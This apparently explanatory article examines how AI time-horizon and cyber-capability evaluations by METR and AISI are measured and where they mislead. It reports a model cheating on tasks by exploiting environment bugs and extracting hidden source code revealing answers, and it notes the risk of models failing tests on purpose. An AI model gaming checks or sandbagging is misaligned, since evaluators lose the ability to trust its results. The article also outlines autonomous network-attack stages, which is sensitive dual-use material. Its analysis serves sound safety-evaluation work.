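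In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve relating success to task length. The fitting procedure had penalized steep slopes, which made every model's curve too shallow. For a strong model, which succeeds on most tasks in the suite, a shallow curve overestimates the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. If such a model succeeds on 80% of 4-hour tasks, a slope of 0.6 gives a 50% horizon of about 20 hours, while a slope of 0.7 gives about 16 hours, or 20% less.

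METR reports that correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The mistake had made 50% horizons too short for weak models and 80% horizons too short in general. The correction did not change how hard any task is for people.

| Revision | Did the human ratings change? | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| New and revised tasks, January | Yes: ratings for 73 new tasks and updates to 26 old ones | Most of the change in horizons, including GPT-5's rise of 55% |
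| Move from Vivaria to Inspect, January | No | A small share of the change |
| Correction to the curve fit, March | No | Recent 50% horizons up to 20% lower |

Comparing horizons from different dates requires knowing which of these changes were made between those dates. METR's January estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 uses the new tasks but predates the March correction, so comparing it with a later model's corrected horizon would understate the progress between the two models.

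### How scoring rules change a horizon

The rule for scoring a model's attempts can matter more than human testers' times. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

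| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three use the same runs and human ratings. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

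Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a 16-hour task, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cases of cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. With METR's average slope, these rates imply horizons of 6, 16 and 43 hours. The real estimates differ even more, partly because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

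Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solves tasks within the rules, but it understates the model's ability if the model took shortcuts on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success includes runs in which the model didn't do the work that the human time is based on, such as a run in which it copied the answer to a task that takes a human 16 hours.

Whether evaluators discard a cheating attempt or mark it as a failure matters less for human testers. METR's time ratings use only successful attempts, so the rating is the same either way.

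Detecting cheating takes judgement. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review those runs before the final scoring. METR also suspects that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat. An evaluator could state the rules more clearly, but should then check whether the new wording also changes how long people take.

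### Defective tasks

In January, METR removed 15 tasks and modified 40, mainly because of ambiguous instructions, loopholes and scoring errors. Assuming it left the single-step tasks alone, these 55 tasks make up more than half of the 104 longer tasks in the original set. They had already been through quality checks and hundreds of human attempts, so piloting doesn't find every fault.

Impossible tasks shorten measured horizons, especially at high success rates. Suppose one task in ten is impossible at every length, and a model otherwise follows METR's formula with a slope of 0.6. Its success rate can't exceed 90%. The impossible tasks reduce the length at which it succeeds half the time by 23%, and the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time by 55%.

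METR's repairs probably removed some errors of this kind, but their separate effect is unclear because METR introduced them together with the new tasks. METR also sometimes has to fix tasks during an evaluation. Re-running a few models on the old and repaired versions of the same tasks would isolate the effect of the repairs. Human testers would need to be new to the task, since anyone who had solved the old version would already know the answer.

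### Leaked solutions

A leaked solution will make a model's horizon too long if it enters the model's training data, but if human testers read it, their times will be too short, as will the horizons based on those times.

METR has tested one remedy, recalculating horizons without the 34 tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public. These include all five remaining RE-Bench tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts at four of them, compared with 0% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.5.

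METR had reasons to doubt that a leak caused this, although it looks like what a leak would produce. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The model also does well on other tasks that, like RE-Bench's, involve optimising a score. Excluding RE-Bench also removes five eight-hour tasks from a suite that has few long ones, so the horizon could have changed a lot even without a leak.

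A model can still have an advantage on tasks whose solutions are private. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could train a model on similar problems, perhaps without intending to affect the measurement. New private tasks on different topics would be a better test, but human testers would need to be timed on each one.

### Testers who use AI

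When paid testers use AI undetected, time ratings get shorter, as they do in competition records. If one tester in five secretly uses a model and finishes four times as fast, the geometric mean of all the testers' times falls by 24%. If the share rises to two in five the next year, the mean falls by another 24% from the first year's level.

METR's screen recordings help to catch testers using AI, but there doesn't seem to be a published measurement of how much AI use they miss. Anchor tasks are only a partial remedy. They would show that testers had become faster, but if AI speeds up some tasks more than others, a correction based on the anchors would be wrong for the other tasks.

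Evaluators could instead let testers use AI and make AI-assisted professionals the reference population. They would then have to state which model the testers used and collect new times as models improved. Those ratings would reflect how long the work takes with current tools, so evaluators could put them on the same scale as older, unassisted times only if people had attempted a set of anchor tasks both with and without AI.

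### Longer and more open-ended tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already complete most of its tasks. In May, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes an appendix on estimating difficulty and timing human testers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none useful.

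When people grade the results, evaluators have to keep the grading standards steady. If graders become stricter, fewer human attempts will pass and the task will seem harder, even though neither the task nor the testers have changed. Educational testers check for this by slipping previously marked essays into each new batch and seeing whether they get the same marks. Evaluators could do the same with old research proposals or reports, including some by human testers.

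## How difficulty estimates are used to judge dangerous capabilities

Developers and governments use evaluation results to decide whether to release a model, what safeguards it needs and how urgently to warn possible victims. Difficulty estimates can support three arguments: that a model lacks a dangerous capability because it fails tasks easier than the harmful activity, that it may have the capability because it passes tasks few people can do, or that models are approaching the capability at a certain rate. These arguments have different weak points. For example, a uniform error in the time ratings leaves the estimated rate unchanged but can invalidate a claim that a model can do a full day of expert work.

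### Failing tasks that are easier than the harm

METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* uses difficulty estimates to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability. METR tested DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, on 83 tasks related to cyberattacks, AI research, software engineering and self-replication. It designed all the tasks to be easier than real autonomous cybercrime, replication or AI research. The model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that took human experts 30 minutes. METR found no strong evidence that it could carry out cyberattacks better than an expert who spent more than half an hour on them.

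Without human times, METR could only have ranked DeepSeek-V3 below OpenAI's o1 and above GPT-4o. The human attempts also make it unlikely that faulty tasks caused most of DeepSeek-V3's failures, because experts had completed all but 12 of the tasks.

The argument relies on the assumption that a model that fails an easier task will also fail a harder one. This is only roughly true. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. For example, Claude Code solved hacking challenges that most people in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues had failed. A model could therefore fail many of METR's tasks and still carry out an attack that happens to suit it.

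Evaluators also have to get a model to perform as well as it can, and METR made only a basic effort to do this with DeepSeek-V3. The model sometimes repeated the same action many times, and it did better when METR changed the software that turned its output into commands. METR thought further training for this kind of work could improve the model's results considerably. METR's tests weren't designed to catch a model that fails on purpose.

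A model that usually fails at a task can still complete it if given enough attempts. With METR's average slope, a model with a 30-minute horizon succeeds at an 8-hour task about 8% of the time. Ten independent attempts would give it a 58% chance of at least one success. The real chance is lower because failures on a task tend to repeat, but an attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed doesn't need a model that succeeds half the time.

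In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) made a similar argument about Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model solved 11 of 50 unpublished CTF tasks, including 1 of the 12 hard ones, and they judged that it couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities. But it could run only 30 commands per task, and a human expert with the same limit might also fail many of the hard tasks, so the model's failures are weaker evidence than they seem. The conclusion was probably still right, since the model often made simple syntax errors.

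### Passing tasks that need scarce skill

Poor effort by evaluators is less likely to undermine the argument that a model may have a dangerous capability than the argument that it lacks one. One genuine success proves that the model can do that task, and a better setup could only reveal more ability. The argument for a dangerous capability fails if the task didn't need scarce skill, if the model already knew the answer or cheated, or if a real attack involves obstacles that the task leaves out.

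AISI sorts its CTF tasks into four skill levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced a year later, succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time.

These levels describe who can do a task rather than how long it takes, so an expert-level task could be quick, like the ten-minute encryption task. AISI's post doesn't define the levels, so the 73% is hard to compare with human performance. Mythos Preview is less reliable than experts if "expert-level" means that nearly all experts succeed, but much more reliable if it means that only experts ever succeed and most of them fail.

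AISI also gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on practitioner and expert tasks, compared with 2.5 million on the two lower levels. A direct comparison between the lower and upper levels would therefore reflect differences in both task difficulty and token budget.

### AISI's 80% horizon and its revised trend

To track change over time, AISI calculates time horizons from its narrow cyber suite, whose time ratings are mostly expert estimates. It focuses on the 80% horizon, which for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes of expert time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. Because AISI uses the 80% standard, its figures look much shorter than the 50% horizons that METR and Lyptus Research report. Assuming METR's average slope, Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon would be about 80 minutes. The 80% standard is more relevant to attacks in which a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

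AISI keeps the token budget fixed so that a newer model can't look better merely because it had more tokens, but this makes the estimated time horizons too short. In its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the fixed budget, and expects that models would still improve with more. Recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so the fixed budget probably makes progress look slower than a larger one would.

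In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons doubled every 8 months, at both the 50% and 80% success rates. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes would reach about eight and a half hours after five doublings, which take 40 months at the older rate and 23.5 months at the newer one. The revision would therefore leave 16.5 fewer months to prepare.

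The newer estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left models out one at a time, so it doesn't depend on any single model. Because this check leaves the human times unchanged, it can't detect an error in the ratings of the longest tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then greatly exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of faster growth.

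### Why near-perfect scores leave the horizon uncertain

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did so well that the suite could no longer measure them properly. Mythos Preview solved the suite's six longest tasks, rated at 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth when AISI removed the token limit.

Suppose a model attempts six 12-hour tasks once each and solves them all. The table shows how likely this is for three horizons, assuming METR's average slope and independent attempts.

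| True 80% horizon | Predicted success on each task | Chance of solving all six |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 80% | 26% |
| 100 hours | 96% | 79% |
| 1,000 hours | 99.5% | 97% |

The perfect score is some evidence against a 12-hour horizon, but it barely distinguishes 100 hours from 1,000. More attempts at the same six tasks would mainly raise the lower limit on the horizon. To find an upper limit, AISI needs tasks that the model sometimes fails.

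Failures on shorter tasks affect the fitted curve, but a failure on a 20-minute task is weak evidence of how reliability falls beyond 12 hours. GPT-5.5 had failures on only one long task, and these disappeared when the token limit was removed, so they reflect the token budget more than the task's difficulty. According to AISI, success rates without the limit are so high that horizons cannot be calculated.

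A saturated suite also can't support the argument that a model lacks a capability, because there are no longer any failures to point to.

### The Last Ones

AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps, partly to test models on longer tasks. One range, "The Last Ones", is the 32-step attack on a corporate network discussed earlier, which AISI's post on Mythos Preview estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to scout the network, steal credentials, move between machines and take programs apart to see how they work, all to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI groups the steps into nine milestones, so models that don't finish still get a score.

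Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of its first 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. It was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

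A model that finishes a 20-hour task doesn't necessarily have a 20-hour horizon. With METR's average slope, success in 3 of 10 attempts at such a task implies a 50% horizon of 7.5 hours, and success in 6 of 10 implies 32 hours. Chance alone could easily produce that difference in ten attempts. AISI had only two ranges, so it doesn't use them to estimate horizons.

Completing The Last Ones shows that a model can plan and carry out a long chain of dependent steps, an ability that individual CTF tasks don't test. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks without human help, once someone had gained access to them.

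But the model started inside a network that nobody was defending, and it was not penalized for actions that would have set off security alerts. In a defended network, small risks of detection add up over 32 steps. If each step carried an independent 2% chance of detection, an attacker would finish unnoticed 52% of the time, and at 5% per step only 19% of the time. The 20-hour estimate has the same limitation, since a person trying to stay hidden would probably work more slowly.

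### A harder range with other evidence of difficulty

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduces a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the goal. The goal is to recover an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password).

*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, by Mathur, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. Twelve successes in a row rule out only success rates below about 78% on this network. Help Net Security gives a median run of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Those hours are the models' running time, so they aren't comparable with the 20 human hours for The Last Ones. The five months that AISI spent building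 Zero Energy aren't a human completion time either.

The reported evidence that Zero Energy is hard comes from its design, reviewers and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every run. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the goal. This resembles a failed human attempt, but reviewing a design doesn't let someone probe a running network and test ideas on it, as an attacker can. AISI's own checks also missed a router error that let the models reach internal servers from the start, though it gave them no passwords.

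AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If AISI had measured how long people take to solve the range, it could have compared that prediction with its trend in time horizons. The prediction might still have been wrong, because a human time measured on one network can't capture how well a task suits a model.

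The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for the same network, where the models might do better with more tokens or better software. It doesn't apply to their chances against a real company, because the simulated network had automated protection but no security team, and AISI had turned off some Windows defences for technical reasons.

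### Which phases of an attack take the most work

A model can be dangerous even if it can do only the part of an attack that takes people longest. To find the slowest parts, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten offensive security experts at Google about 13 major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts estimated how many days of work a typical cyber expert at Google would need to repeat each phase without AI.

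Each expert assessed two attacks, using a description of what the attackers did in every phase, and gave ranges instead of single numbers. Seven attacks had two assessors, who read each other's reasoning and could revise their estimates. The other six had one assessor each, and a second expert commented anonymously.

The researchers converted days of work into money at a salary of $500,000 a year. They called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total estimated resources.

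| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious software) | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
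| Installation | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |

Weaponization takes about 103 days of work on average and reconnaissance about 22, assuming 250 working days a year. The shares are more informative than the costs because a single attack can dominate an average cost. For example, excluding SolarWinds lowers the average cost of actions on objectives from $525,000 to $16,500.

The shares also limit how much work AI could save by speeding up one phase. If a model eliminated the work of weaponization, the typical attack would still need about 64% of the original work. But a phase that takes an expert little work may still stop an unskilled attacker completely, because a typical expert at Google can do work that most criminals can't.

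The experts knew what the attackers had done, so hindsight bias probably made their estimates too low for phases that involve a lot of searching. This matters most for weaponization, where finding an unknown vulnerability can take months. Correcting the error would probably make weaponization an even larger share of the total.

The researchers chose their 50 CTF tasks to test the skills that the bottlenecks require. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a success rate of 30% on malware development and 11% on gathering information, the skills closest to the two most common bottlenecks. It did best, at 40%, on avoiding detection and identification, a skill that many hacking benchmarks don't test.

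### From benchmark tasks to estimates of harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to estimate the damage itself. They object that passing a capability threshold shows neither how much harm to expect nor how much a safeguard would prevent. Each of their nine models of AI-enabled attacks combines four quantities:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

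They first use threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model with a given level of performance on Cybench or BountyBench, another security benchmark.

Suppose 100 criminals each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $50,000 of damage per success. The expected damage is $2.5 million a year. If AI raises the number of criminals to 120, their attempts to 15 and their success rate to 8%, the damage rises to $7.2 million, almost three times as much, although no input rose by more than 60%. The researchers' real inputs are ranges, so they draw thousands of combinations of values at random to produce a spread of possible totals.

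Human difficulty data affect these models through how the experts interpret benchmark results. An expert who hears that an AI model solved a task with a two-hour first solve time, and mistakes that for a typical professional's time, will probably underestimate the skill involved.

This step from benchmark scores to attackers' behaviour is the weakest. In a Delphi study of one of the nine scenarios, nine experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. A CTF score is some evidence of whether an attack will work, but very little evidence of how many people will become attackers. The disagreement also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models.

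The language models used in place of experts gave lower risk estimates than the human experts did, with less uncertainty, especially for highly capable AI.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The models are more useful for showing which estimates most affect the result and where experts disagree. The models are also limited by their benchmarks, because once AI reliably solves every task, further progress can't change the score, even if the risk keeps growing.

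### What decisions have rested on

METR used human performance to judge DeepSeek-V3's capabilities in AI research as well as in cyberattacks. On RE-Bench, the model did about as well in eight hours as an expert at the 24th percentile, based on 71 attempts by 61 people. METR thought this was probably not enough to speed up AI progress significantly. The percentile is easier to interpret than a raw score, but METR still had to judge how good a model must be to accelerate a whole field, because that threshold can't be determined from human results.

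Rodriguez and colleagues used success rates at four difficulty levels to reach their conclusion about Gemini 2.0 Flash. The levels came from expert judgement and comparison with public tasks, not from timed attempts.

For the strongest recent models, other evidence seems to matter more than difficulty estimates. Diario TI reports that OpenAI places both Astra models at the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, the models' behaviour on Zero Energy supports that classification. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This evidence is about the kind of work the models can do and doesn't depend on how many hours a person would need.

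Once a model has a dangerous capability, the decision to release it depends on whether its safeguards work, which difficulty estimates don't measure. AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get the models to do. Evaluators have to test the safeguards separately by trying to get past them.

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results by advising organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the test didn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations on their own.

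Haigh also expects models that anyone can download to reach this level during 2027, when safeguards will matter less because users can remove them. AISI found that recent downloadable models match the cyber performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so the same lag would put a downloadable equivalent between January and April 2027. This estimate doesn't depend on human testers' times, but it assumes that the lag, which was measured on easier tests, also holds for networks like Zero Energy.
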